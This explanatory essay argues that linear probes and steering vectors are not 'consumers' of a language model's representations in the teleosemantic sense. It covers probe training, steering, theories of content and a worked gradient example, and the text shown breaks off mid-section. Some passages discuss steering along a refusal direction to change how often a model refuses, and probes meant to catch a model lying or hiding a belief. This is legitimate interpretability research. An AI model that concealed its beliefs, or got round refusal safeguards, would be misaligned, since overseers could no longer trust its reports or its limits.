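# Why linear probes and steering vectors are not consumers of a model's internal representations

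## What probes and steering vectors do, and the mistake about them

Linear probes and steering vectors are tools for studying how a neural network works internally. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the network's input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the numbers the network computes while processing it. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to those internal numbers to change the network's output. Researchers use both on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and both appear in arguments about whether such a model represents the world or has beliefs about it.

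Teleosemantics is a family of philosophical accounts that explain representation in terms of function, in the sense in which a heart has the function of pumping blood. Its best-known versions require a consumer, a mechanism whose function is to respond to the representation. Descriptions of probing and steering often suggest that the probe or the vector is the consumer, or at least that its success proves that a consumer exists.

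### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), the vector for "bat" might at first carry information about both sports and animals, then lose the animal information if "baseball" came earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

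An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position. Activations exist only during the computation. The weights, the numbers learned in training, stay the same from one input to the next.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, a layer turns h into

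h + Attn(h) + MLP(h + Attn(h)),

leaving aside a rescaling step. The activation at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added to it. This running sum is the residual stream.

Later layers "read" from the stream by multiplying the vector by matrices of weights and working on the result. An attention head, one of several units that run side by side in an attention module, has three such matrices, each of which turns the vector into one with far fewer entries. Only some of what the stream carries survives this multiplication. If every later matrix sends a certain part of the vector to nearly zero, that part has almost no effect on the output, even if an outside observer could easily find it.

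A feature is a property of the input that the activations carry, often along one direction. "Being about France" lies along a direction if some fixed vector u has a high dot product (the sum of the products of their matching entries) with the activation vector h for texts about France and a low one for other texts. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if it is also causally relevant to how the concept shows up in the model. That definition is reasonable for their purposes, but here it would assume an answer to whether the model uses what a researcher can find in it.

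### How researchers train a linear probe

According to the history in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes on image classifiers, and in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell applied them to language models to predict whether statements were true.

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for truth. She gathers statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and labels each one true or false. She runs every statement through the model and stores the activation h from one layer, often at the last token. The model stays frozen, meaning that none of its weights change. Then she fits the formula

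p = σ(w·h + b)

to the stored pairs of activation and label. Here w is a vector as long as h, b is a single number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that p can serve as the probability that the statement is true. Fitting means adjusting w and b, and nothing else, until the average error on the training examples is as small as possible. The usual measure of error is the logistic loss, which *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, writes as log(1 + e^(−ys)). In that expression s is the probe's score, w·h + b, and y is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. The loss is close to zero when the score is large and has the right sign, and it grows when the sign is wrong.

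Suppose each activation has two numbers, which average (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. With w = (2, 0) and b = −4, the average true statement scores 2, which gives p = 0.88, and the average false one scores −2, which gives p = 0.12.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on statements that were not used to fit it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), for example, used 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing. A shortcut skips the fitting and uses the mean activation for true statements minus the mean for false ones as w. In the toy case this gives (2, 0) again. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares these "mass-mean" probes with fitted linear ones and reports that the mass-mean probes were reasonably accurate, but the fitted probes did better.

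A good test score shows that the label is decodable, meaning that a classifier of this kind can recover it from the activations. Barez and colleagues also advise running a control task, in which the same kind of probe has to learn random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the score reflects the probe's own capacity more than anything in the model. The researcher supplies the labels and receives p, which is never passed to the model.

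### How researchers build and apply a steering vector

Steering also starts from stored activations. To steer a model towards refusing requests, researchers collect one set of prompts that the model refuses and a matched set that it answers, and subtract the means:

v = mean of h over refused prompts − mean of h over answered prompts.

During a later run, their code intercepts the activation at a chosen layer and replaces h with h + αv. α sets the strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. The later layers compute on the altered sum with their weights unchanged. In the toy case, adding v = (2, 0) to the average false statement, (1, 1), moves it to the average true statement, (3, 1). Barez and colleagues report that interventions along a refusal direction can strongly change how often a model refuses, although the results vary between models and experimental settings.

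The vector v is computed in the same way as a mass-mean probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* traces the shift along the difference of means to a steering method that Li and colleagues published in 2023. Marks and Tegmark later used the same direction as a classifier. The weights of a trained probe can also serve as a steering vector. Whether a vector is a probe or a steering vector depends on whether the researcher takes its dot product with h or adds it to h.

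### Two inferences that go too far

One form of the mistake is to conclude that something uses a feature because a probe reads it. The other is to conclude that a steering vector uses the feature because adding the vector changes the output.

When a linear probe recovers a property from an activation, a later layer could recover it in a single step too, but the probe doesn't show that any layer does. The inference that the model uses the property is somewhat plausible, because later layers also begin by multiplying the stream by a matrix. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) records the opinion that a linear probe is "thought to reveal features that are used by the original model", whereas a more complex probe might infer features that the network does not use. However, as Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation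 uses. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), treats this as a general problem for probing, because the method relies on information (a correlation between activity and states of the world) rather than use (the part that the activity plays downstream).

Li and colleagues, for example, trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe two ways in which such a result could mislead. First, the activations might contain only a record of the moves, and a probe that had learned the rules of Othello could work out the board from that. A linear probe is too simple to do this,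 but the probes with the 1.7% error rate were nonlinear. Second, the model might track the board, but the probe might pick up some other trace of it that the model ignores. To rule out both possibilities, Goldstein and Levinstein turn to experiments in which researchers edit the activations and check whether the model's moves change to fit the edited board.

Editing a representation is much better evidence that the model uses it than decoding it is, and steering is a kind of editing. If adding a vector changes the output, something downstream is sensitive to the addition. This doesn't show that the vector itself uses anything, since it is a fixed list of numbers supplied by the researcher and seemingly can't respond differently to different inputs. Nor does it show that the addition resembles anything the model produces unaided. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested that resemblance in *When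 Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, using vectors that make one model put verbs into the past tense and another translate English into Spanish. They compared each vector with the natural change in activation between prompts that demonstrate the task properly and prompts with scrambled examples. The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change for past tense and 26 times as long for translation. The vectors had very little effect at natural length.

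Shih and colleagues also transplanted the activation from a proper prompt into the scrambled run at that one layer. This produced less than 2% of the gain from replacing the activations at all the remaining layers too. The result shows that a vector can change the answer without restoring the state that the model normally computes from. They had picked the two settings because steering worked well there, so the result is not evidence of how steering behaves in general.

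### From decoding to belief

Papers often move from describing a readout to describing a belief within a single sentence. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On easy questions, their probes could predict the final answer long before the text revealed it, and they write that "this belief can be probed from the activations of the model". The probes show only that the answer is decodable. These probes pool over many token positions; ordinary linear probes did hardly better than chance. As further evidence, they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, so that its own later layers had to use the information.

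In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) use both tools to draw conclusions about a model's beliefs. They had the model rate how happy or sad a story was after each sentence, and fitted linear probes to predict those ratings from its activations. They describe the good fit as "suggesting that belief is encoded linearly", and then add steering vectors to the model's activations "to influence its beliefs". They define a belief as a probability distribution over concepts, which they estimate from the ratings. Their statements are defensible under that definition, but a reader who takes "belief" in its ordinary sense will conclude much more than the experiment supports.

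Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) suggest in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that an answer probe may instead be reading the word that the model is about to write. They took puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. From the activations there, a small probe identified the upcoming candidate 96.6% of the time, against a chance level of 23.4%. A probe of the same design, trained on the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, against a chance level of 18.6%. But in a setting closer to that of Boppana and colleagues, with a different model, general-knowledge questions and a probe that pools over positions, the final answer was much easier to read than the upcoming candidate. Han and colleagues changed too many things at once to say why the result reversed.

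The difference matters most for claims that a model believes something other than what it says. Safety researchers would like a lie detector for language models, and a probe that disagrees with the model's answer looks like one. The disagreement suggests concealment if the probe reads a belief, but it may have a more ordinary explanation if the probe reads only decodable information. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answers YES to every question about validity and so scores exactly 50%, although its activations separate the valid cases from the invalid ones. The margin between the model's output scores for YES and NO already ranks the cases well, and moving the cut-off between the two answers raises accuracy to 81%. The information had therefore reached the output, but the cut-off was badly placed. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*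 (2026) raises a related objection to experiments in which a model is supposed to keep a secret word in mind. A readout may show only which word the model favours when asked, rather than one it committed to earlier. A developer who mistakes decodable information for belief may accuse a model of lying when its answers are only miscalibrated, or trust a reassuring probe when the behaviour depends on another part of the activation.

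Researchers disagree about how much use a representation requires. Baker, Lange and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the notions of representation current in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy into three levels. A state may count as a representation because it carries information, because the information is in a usable format, or because the system uses it. A successful linear probe is evidence that a state carries information in an accessible format. Teleosemantic theories require more, including a history of selection or learning that gave the parts of the system their functions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the training of language models supplies such a history. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the requirement is much harder to meet and concludes that the activations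 of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together. Neither view settles whether a probe or steering vector, which a researcher attaches to a finished model, can be the consumer that teleosemantics requires. If it cannot, the remaining question is whether any part of the model could be.

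## What a consumer is in teleosemantics

Teleosemantic theories are meant to explain how a physical state, such as a pattern of activity in nerve cells, can represent something. They must also explain how it can misrepresent, since a state that could never be false would hardly count as a belief. Teleosemanticists use the notion of function mainly to explain this kind of error.

### Why causes alone do not fix content

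On a causal theory of content, a certain state of Joan's brain might mean "cat" because cats cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) presents the simplest version, the crude causal theory, which holds that a state of type R represents that an F is present if and only if every R is caused by the presence of an F.

Suppose that a small fox runs past and puts Joan into this state. We would ordinarily say that she now falsely believes there is a cat. But since a fox caused this state, the cause that all states of this type share is "a cat or a small fox". The theory therefore implies that Joan's state means "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. The cause of any apparent mistake becomes part of the meaning in the same way, so no state can be false. This is the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to the philosopher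 Jerry Fodor and refers to the unwanted "or".

Interpreting a probe raises a similar difficulty, because activations that correlate with whether a sentence is true may correlate just as well with how familiar it is.

One repair is to count only the causes at work when nothing has gone wrong. But it is difficult to identify those occasions without relying on the idea of correct representation, which is what needs explaining. The biological distinction between what an item does and what its function is seems suitable here. If damage stops a pineal gland from secreting melatonin, secreting melatonin is still its function. Teleosemantic theories use this distinction to explain the difference between true and false representations.

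### Etiological function

The relevant kind of function is etiological. An item's etiological function is the effect that explains why selection favoured earlier items of the same type. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* gives the example of kidneys, which natural selection favoured because they filtered waste from the blood. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but selection did not favour them for the sound, so thumping is not one of their functions, even though it is useful to doctors.

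The history that counts may be fairly recent. Penguins' flippers descend from forelimbs that helped their ancestors to fly, but flying is not the function of a flipper. Several philosophers also allow functions that come from learning or conditioning rather than evolution, and Justin Garson would include any process in which some items persist and others do not, even if nothing makes copies of itself. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* uses the example of a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. Pressing the lever is a function of the capacity the rat acquired, because the results of earlier behaviour shaped that capacity. Without an extension of this kind, teleosemantics would not apply to artificial neural networks, which have no evolutionary past.

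The same article also accepts functions that come from deliberate design. A trackpad, for example, has the function of moving a cursor because its designers intended it to. But an intention is itself a representation, so using such functions to explain where representation comes from would be circular. Theorists who want to explain original content, meaning content that does not derive from anyone's interpretation, therefore rely on selection and learning.

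Another view, which Robert Cummins made popular, defines a part's function without reference to its history, as whatever the part contributes to the activity of the larger system that a scientist wants to analyse. Defenders of the etiological definition reply that this view can't adequately account for malfunction. They argue that if a function is what a part can currently do, a broken part no longer has that function. The theory of content then can't explain misrepresentation as a difference between what a part is supposed to do and what it does.

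### Millikan's account, step by step

Ruth Millikan set out the most influential teleosemantic theory in 1984. On her account, every representation is a message that passes from a producer to one or more consumers. The producer is a mechanism whose function is to generate the representation, and the consumers respond to it. Some authors call them the sender and the receivers.

When a beaver notices danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The splash is the representation. The producer is the beaver that slaps, or some mechanism inside it, and the consumers are the beavers that dive, or the mechanisms inside them that make them dive. In a frog, the producer and consumer are parts of the same animal. The producer is the visual system, which generates a nerve signal when something small and dark moves nearby. The consumer is the set of motor mechanisms that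 respond by shooting out the tongue.

Millikan capitalizes "Normal" when she uses it as a technical term. A Normal explanation describes how an item performed its function on the past occasions that account for why it spread or survived. Normal conditions are the circumstances that such an explanation has to include. For a heart, they include a supply of oxygen, a closed circuit of blood vessels and regular electrical impulses. A more detailed explanation would add where the impulses come from, and a complete one would even include gravity. Content depends on the least detailed explanation that still accounts for the success.

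The producer and the consumer must also fit each other, because selection or learning has shaped them to cooperate. Artiga turns this requirement into two conditions on a producer P, a consumer C, a representation R and a state of affairs S:

- One of P's functions is to help C by producing R whenever S holds.
- C's function is to bring about some effect E, and S appears in the least detailed Normal explanation of how C brings it about.

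Beavers seem to satisfy both. Slapping the water would have achieved nothing if other beavers had ignored it, and diving at every splash would have wasted their time if splashes had been unrelated to danger. In *A Consumer‐Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals*, Stegmann (2009) objects that many animal signals lack this sort of cooperation.

The content of R is S, the state of affairs to which R must correspond if the consumer is to perform its function in the Normal way. In the case of the splash, the consumer's function is to get beavers out of danger. Diving did this, and so helped the mechanism to spread, only when there was danger nearby. Beavers that dived when there was none only lost time and energy. The splash therefore means that there is danger.

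In the frog, the consumer is the tongue mechanism, and its function is to supply food. When its strikes fed the frog's ancestors, the nerve signal coincided with something nutritious within reach, so the signal means roughly "there is frog food here now". It does not mean "there is a fly", because an equally nutritious beetle would also have fed the frog.

Millikan's theory allows a signal to be false. If a frog snaps at a small dark pellet, the pellet has caused the signal, so the crude causal theory would have to include pellets in the signal's meaning. Millikan's theory excludes them because pellets never fed the frog's ancestors and so don't help explain why the tongue mechanism exists. The frog's signal is therefore false, as is the splash a beaver makes when a harmless branch falls.

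Normal conditions need not be common. Artiga points out that a sperm cell can perform its function only if an ovum is present, yet very few sperm cells ever meet one. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, makes the same point about alarm calls. Suppose that vervet monkeys give their eagle call so readily that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. Looking up benefits the monkeys only on the rare occasions when there is a real eagle. That benefit explains the call, so the call still means "eagle" even though it is usually false. A theory that assigned content by the strongest correlation would probably get this case wrong.

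Most representations also belong to a system. A beaver's splash corresponds to danger at the place and time of the splash, so changing the place or time of the splash changes the place or time of the danger it represents. Millikan calls this a mapping rule. Honeybees follow a more complex rule. When a returning bee performs a "waggle dance", the direction of her run corresponds to the direction of the nectar, and the length of the run or its number of waggles corresponds to the distance. A dance that no bee has performed before still has a content, because selection favoured the mechanisms for following the rule, and the rule covers new dances too.

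### Why causing an effect is not enough

A beaver's splash affects many things that aren't consumers of it, such as the leaves floating nearby. A careful observer could work out from a leaf's movement that a beaver had slapped the water. But the leaf still isn't a consumer, because it doesn't have the function of moving when beavers splash, and no leaf exists because earlier leaves moved that way.

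It isn't enough for the affected part to have a function, either. Blood vessels in the human brain widen near active nerve cells, and functional MRI scanners detect the resulting change in blood flow. Suppose the same thing happens in frogs. When the visual signal occurs, vessels around the active cells widen, and this is probably one of their functions, since working cells need oxygen. But the vessels do their job equally well whether the frog is looking at a fly or a pellet. The presence of food doesn't help explain their success, so they are not consumers of a signal about food. At most, they consume a different message, that these cells need oxygen.

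A consumer of R as a representation of S must therefore have the function of varying its activity with R, and its success in the cases that shaped it must have depended on S. An effect that happens to be useful on one occasion is not enough. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that heads for a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. The belief led to a drink, but it was false, and it did not perform the function of such beliefs, which is to fit behaviour to where the water is.

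Papineau treats a consumer's interpretation of a state as action. A mechanism interprets a state as a sign of danger if, in performing its function, it responds in a way that suits danger. It does not have to understand anything or think about danger. This account avoids a regress that arises if a sign gets its meaning from an interpreter's thought, as when English speakers interpret an English sentence. That thought also has a content, and if that content needs another interpretation, the explanation never ends.

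### Output, input or both

Theorists disagree about whether the consumer's side or the producer's side determines what a representation means. Papineau says the consumer's side does. Suppose a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and the purpose of the response is some end E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B leads to E. Vervet monkeys, for example, run into trees when they hear one call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. These responses suit leopards, eagles and snakes respectively. On Papineau's account, the calls get their meanings from this fit between response and predator, and the events that prompt a monkey to call make no difference.

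The end E can be more immediate than survival. Papineau uses the idea of a specific function, roughly the most immediate effect that a component has the function of producing. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. Circulating oxygen is a further effect, which may fail because the lungs are faulty. A consumer's specific function may be to produce another representation. In the visual system, some mechanisms detect edges and others use the results to construct representations of whole objects. An edge detector's output represents edges because the next mechanism uses it in a way that suits edges. That mechanism's output represents objects because of how later mechanisms use it. A consumer can therefore be one stage in a chain of internal processing, several steps away from any movement.

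Fred Dretske began from the input. In his terminology, a state indicates a condition if the condition holds and the state, given certain background circumstances, guarantees that it does. Nothing can indicate an absent condition, so indication alone leaves no room for error. Dretske therefore identified a state's content with what the state has the function of indicating, since a state can fail to perform its function, just as a heart can fail to pump.

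A state can indicate something distant only by indicating nearer things as well, a problem Dretske illustrated with bacteria that steer by magnetism. When a frog sees a fly, its visual state also carries information about the light reaching its eyes, so selection for indicating the fly is also selection for indicating the light. In 1986 Dretske answered that an animal's state represents the distant thing if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect it, because the state then has no fixed set of nearer causes to represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records doubts about whether this answer works. The answer also seems to imply that innate perception can't be mistaken, and Dretske later appears to have dropped learning as a general requirement.

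Karen Neander's theory, which she restricted to sensory and perceptual states, does not need a consumer to determine content. In her theory, a visual state represents red if the system that produces it has the function of producing it in response to red. She excluded nearer causes, such as the light from red things, by arguing that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the red things, not vice versa.

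On Neander's theory, the frog's signal instead means "something small, dark and moving is here". Selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no frog had, and the frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nutritional value, so selection could only favour a response to things that look a certain way. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore seen correctly, even though the pellet isn't food, while a frog with brain damage that snaps at an experimenter's hand has misrepresented the hand. Neander argued that contents of this kind suit the science of vision, which normally assumes that the visual system represents surface features before it represents anything deeper.

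Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu illustrates the contrast. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind creatures, among which a mutation produces a brain state in response to red. Kimu with the mutation enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means that the area is free of snorf, because that is why the climbing helped the kimu survive. On Neander's, it means that something is red. Pietroski observes that the kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag, which seems to support the "red" reading. Millikan accepts the surprising result and replies that the property a state represents need not be the one that causes it. For example, a tortoise can think of something as food even though it cannot see that the thing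 is nutritious.

Nicholas Shea's *Consumers need information* (2007) proposes a compromise that keeps the consumer and adds a requirement on input. It responds to a charge of circularity, which Artiga reconstructs in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*. If John wants a beer, believes truly that there is one in the fridge, and gets it, the truth of his belief should help to explain his success. But if a belief's content is simply the condition under which acting on it succeeds, the explanation comes close to "he succeeded because the condition for success held". This has the same defect as the explanation in Molière's play that a drug puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue".

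Shea's remedy is to require that R also carry information about the condition C, in the sense that

P(C | R) > P(C | not R).

The correlation must hold within some region and period for a common natural reason, often a causal connection, and it must help explain why the system exists. Shea thinks the correlation gives this explanation some substance because it isn't defined by success.

In *An Input Condition for Teleosemantics?*, published the same year, Millikan replied that truth can explain success without any mention of natural information. According to Artiga, she holds that citing a true representation rules out other reasons for success and is a better explanation than Shea allows. Artiga also defends the standard theory, and argues that if it is circular, Shea's version probably is too.

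Many readers call Millikan's view a consumer theory, and her early writing gives them reason to. In a 1989 passage reproduced in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*, she wrote that looking at the consumer "ought to be all that is needed" to determine whether something is a representation and what its content is. She argued that signs are useless to a system, however much information they contain, unless some part of the system takes them to indicate one thing rather than another. The producer's job is then to make signs that are true as the consumer takes them.

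However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Millikan rejects the label. Her later work also gives the producer a larger role. In 2017 she argued that Normally produced representations always carry natural information about their contents. The producer also matters in her reply to an objection from Neander, who pointed out that a frog does not benefit from an infected fly, or from a healthy fly with a crow beside it. Neander inferred that on Millikan's theory the frog's signal must mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replied that the visual system could have the function of signalling something so specific only if the information reaching the eye distinguished such cases, which it does not. It is still an open question whether this reply is part of her original theory or changes it.

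These theories all make content depend on a history of selection or learning. Papineau appeals to the history of the consumer, Dretske and Neander to the history of whatever produces the state, and Millikan and Shea to both. The theories therefore imply that Swampman, an accidental physical duplicate of a person, has no states with content, because Swampman has no history. A state's present causes and effects are not enough to give it content, and neither is the fact that somebody can read it. Some recent authors keep functions but drop most of the history. Bence Nanay, for example, defines a trait's function as what would contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. Other philosophers have heavily criticised this definition. Shea's 2018 theory instead gives up the clean division between producers and consumers.

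### What the frog's signal means

The disagreement about the frog points to a more general objection. Fodor imagined a pond where the flies are the only small, dark, moving things. Both descriptions of what the frog catches fit its evolutionary success equally well, so the history of selection seems unable to determine whether the function of its visual mechanism is to detect flies or to detect small, dark, moving things. The answer determines whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. If the theorist picks the description, the content depends on the theorist, and the theory has not explained it as a natural fact.

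The problem arises even without that unrealistic coincidence, because selection favours whole chains of effects. In Neander's example, a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes lets their blood take up more oxygen. They can then move to higher ground, where the pasture is richer, so they become healthier and have more offspring. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects, and it is hard to say which one is its function. Similarly, the frog's visual mechanism responded to small dark things, which helped the frog to catch them, which fed it, and each link in this chain suggests a different content.

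Neander and Millikan each have a principled way to choose a definite content, but their answers conflict. Neander asks what the visual system can respond to, and Millikan asks what the tongue mechanism needs. Nicholas Agar combines the two, so that the signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez prefers the natural kind that explains why the relevant properties occur together, which makes the content something like "fly" again. In 1998 Papineau allowed that the content might be indeterminate in simple animals and relied on the structure of beliefs and desires to make it determinate in more complex ones. He no longer accepts the claim about simple animals.

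Bergman argues that indeterminacy may be a real feature of some representations and compares it to the vagueness of a word like "bald", which is meaningful even though it has no exact boundary. He also argues that the indeterminacy need not spread to human beliefs. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the earlier solutions is convincing, then offers another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, holds that the leading theories have ample resources to deal with the problem.

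Bergman's reply seems the most sensible one for the frog, whose behaviour gives little reason to prefer one description over the others. The dispute is about whether the signal means "food", "fly" or "small, dark, moving thing". In each case, the tongue mechanism responds to the signal and exists because such responses succeeded in the past.

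## How training can make later layers consumers of earlier ones

The frog's visual system and its tongue mechanism fit each other because natural selection shaped them together. Training could play the same role in a neural network, because it adjusts all the layers together to reduce a single measure of error. If a language model contains any consumers in the teleosemantic sense, its later layers are the best candidates.

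### How the error reaches an early layer

Developers train networks by gradient descent. They run the network on an example, measure the loss, and change each weight slightly in the direction that would lower it. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. The rule for a weight θ is

new θ = θ − η · ∂L/∂θ,

where L is the loss and η is the step size. The gradient, ∂L/∂θ, is the rate at which the loss would change if θ increased and every other weight stayed the same.

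To see what the gradient depends on, it helps to cut the network in two at one activation, as Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, does. The upstream part turns the input into the activation h, and the downstream part turns h into the output y, which for simplicity is a single number here. An upstream weight θ can affect the loss only by changing h, and h can affect it only by changing y. The chain rule of calculus multiplies the rates along each route and adds up the routes through the separate entries of h:

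∂L/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂y) · (∂y/∂hᵢ) · (∂hᵢ/∂θ).

The middle factor is the sensitivity of the output to the entry hᵢ, and it depends on the downstream weights. If those weights don't use hᵢ, the factor is zero and hᵢ contributes nothing to the correction of θ, however much information it carries. The error reaches an early layer only through the later weights that use that layer's output.

The correction to a downstream weight also depends on what the upstream part supplies, because the gradient of a weight that multiplies hᵢ contains hᵢ as a factor. If hᵢ is always zero, the weight gets no correction.

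In a transformer, an early layer's contribution stays in the residual stream, so the part of the model downstream of it includes every later layer and the final matrix that produces the token probabilities. A middle layer is a candidate consumer of what earlier layers produce and a candidate producer for later ones, like the edge detectors in Papineau's account of vision.

### A network small enough to work by hand

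Suppose a network receives a statement with truth value t, which is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. It has to output t. Its activation has three entries,

h = (a·t, b·t, 0),

and its output is

y = h₁ + 5·h₃.

Training can change a and b but not the numbers in the output formula. There is no connection from h₂ to the output. The loss is ½(y − t)².

Since h₃ is always zero, y equals a·t. The chain rule gives

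∂L/∂a = (y − t) · 1 · t = a − 1,

∂L/∂b = (y − t) · 0 · t = 0.

The zero in the second line is the missing connection. With a = 0.2 and b = 1 at the start and a step size of 0.5, each update halves the distance between a and 1:

| Updates | a | b | Output for a true statement | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.005 |

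Once a is practically 1 after further training, true statements produce the activation (1, 1, 0) and false ones produce (−1, −1, 0). A probe that uses only the sign of h₂ classifies every statement correctly. But setting h₂ to zero never changes the output, whereas setting h₁ to zero makes the output zero for every statement.

The probe's accuracy could not have revealed this difference. Even before training, when h₁ was only 0.2 or −0.2, a probe on either entry would have scored 100%. A mass-mean probe fitted then would have had w = (0.4, 2, 0), so most of its score would have come from the entry that doesn't affect the output.

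The output is also sensitive to h₃, which is zero for every statement. For a false statement, y = −1, and adding 0.4 to h₃ changes the output to −1 + 5 × 0.4 = +1. Because h₃ was always zero, the factor of 5 had no effect during training. If training could change that factor, its gradient would be (y − t)·h₃, which is always zero, so it would stay at 5. Adding 2 to h₁ also changes the output from −1 to +1, but it gives h₁ the value that a true statement would have produced.

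The output weights in this network are fixed, so it shows only the earlier layer adapting to the later one. To show the later layer adapting too, let the output be c·h₁, with c trainable as well. The gradients are then c(ca − 1) for a and a(ca − 1) for c, so each contains the other weight. Starting from a = 0.2 and c = 1, the first update takes a to 0.6 and c to 1.08. If c were instead fixed at −1, a would go from 0.2 to −0.4, then to −0.7, and on towards −1. A positive h₁ would then come to accompany false statements, because the sign a takes in training depends on the sign of c.

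The missing connection to h₂ is artificial. A trainable weight there, starting at zero, would rise to 0.4 on the first update, because h₂ is useful and the output is still wrong. Later matrices in a real network have weights for nearly every direction in the stream, so information that would lower the loss is unlikely to go completely unused for long. Information is more likely to go unused when it doesn't help with the training task, or when the network already does well without it.

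### Learning as a source of functions

The toy network's parts fit each other, but teleosemantics also requires them to have functions. The theory that extends most easily to this case is Shea's varitel semantics (*Representation in Cognitive Science*, 2018). It starts from "task functions", the outcomes that a system is in some sense supposed to produce.

An outcome is a task function if it is robust and has been stabilised. It is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not do so robustly, but one that also responds to changes in light just about does. An outcome is stabilised if the system produces it now partly because of the consequences of producing such outcomes before. Shea recognises three stabilising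 processes: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to the system's own survival. Deliberate design can take the place of stabilisation.

Shea illustrates this with the mountain chickadee, a bird that hides food and later finds it from many starting points. Any one of three histories would be enough: the bird's ancestors left offspring because they could do this, the bird itself has learned from getting the food, and it is alive because it ate.

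Shea's theory also requires some internal component to have a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation, and this relation must help explain how the system achieves the outcome. In the toy network, h₁'s correlation with t explains why the output is right, while h₂'s equally good correlation with t does not help explain the output. The theory therefore excludes h₂ without relying on a consumer to determine content. That may be an advantage for transformers, because every layer both reads from the residual stream and adds to it, so a strict division into producers and consumers would be somewhat arbitrary.

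Harding applies the theory to language models and notes that task functions are easier to specify for them than for animals, because developers write down the objective. Specifying these functions is still difficult because developers first train a model to predict text and then tune it with different objectives. Models also learn new tasks from examples in a prompt, with no change to their weights, and it is unclear whether this kind of learning stabilises anything.

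Some critics think Shea's conditions are too weak because systems that don't represent anything can meet them. Shea restricts the theory to representations below the level of the whole person and expects beliefs and desires to need a different account. So even if training gives h₁ a content on this theory, it doesn't follow that the network believes anything.

### How a truth signal can emerge from next-token training

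The toy network received t as its input and had t as its target. A language model gets neither, so it is not obvious why it should develop a truth signal. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that such a signal helps predict later tokens, because false statements tend to occur near other false statements. In a set of news articles, they found that about 2.1% of the events mentioned with certainty were marked as not having happened. Two events mentioned with certainty in the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict.

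They built this regularity into artificial training data. Each example had four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that detects a false first pair should stop expecting the correct attribute in the second. If there are very many possible attributes, this detection lowers the average loss on the last token by

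H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

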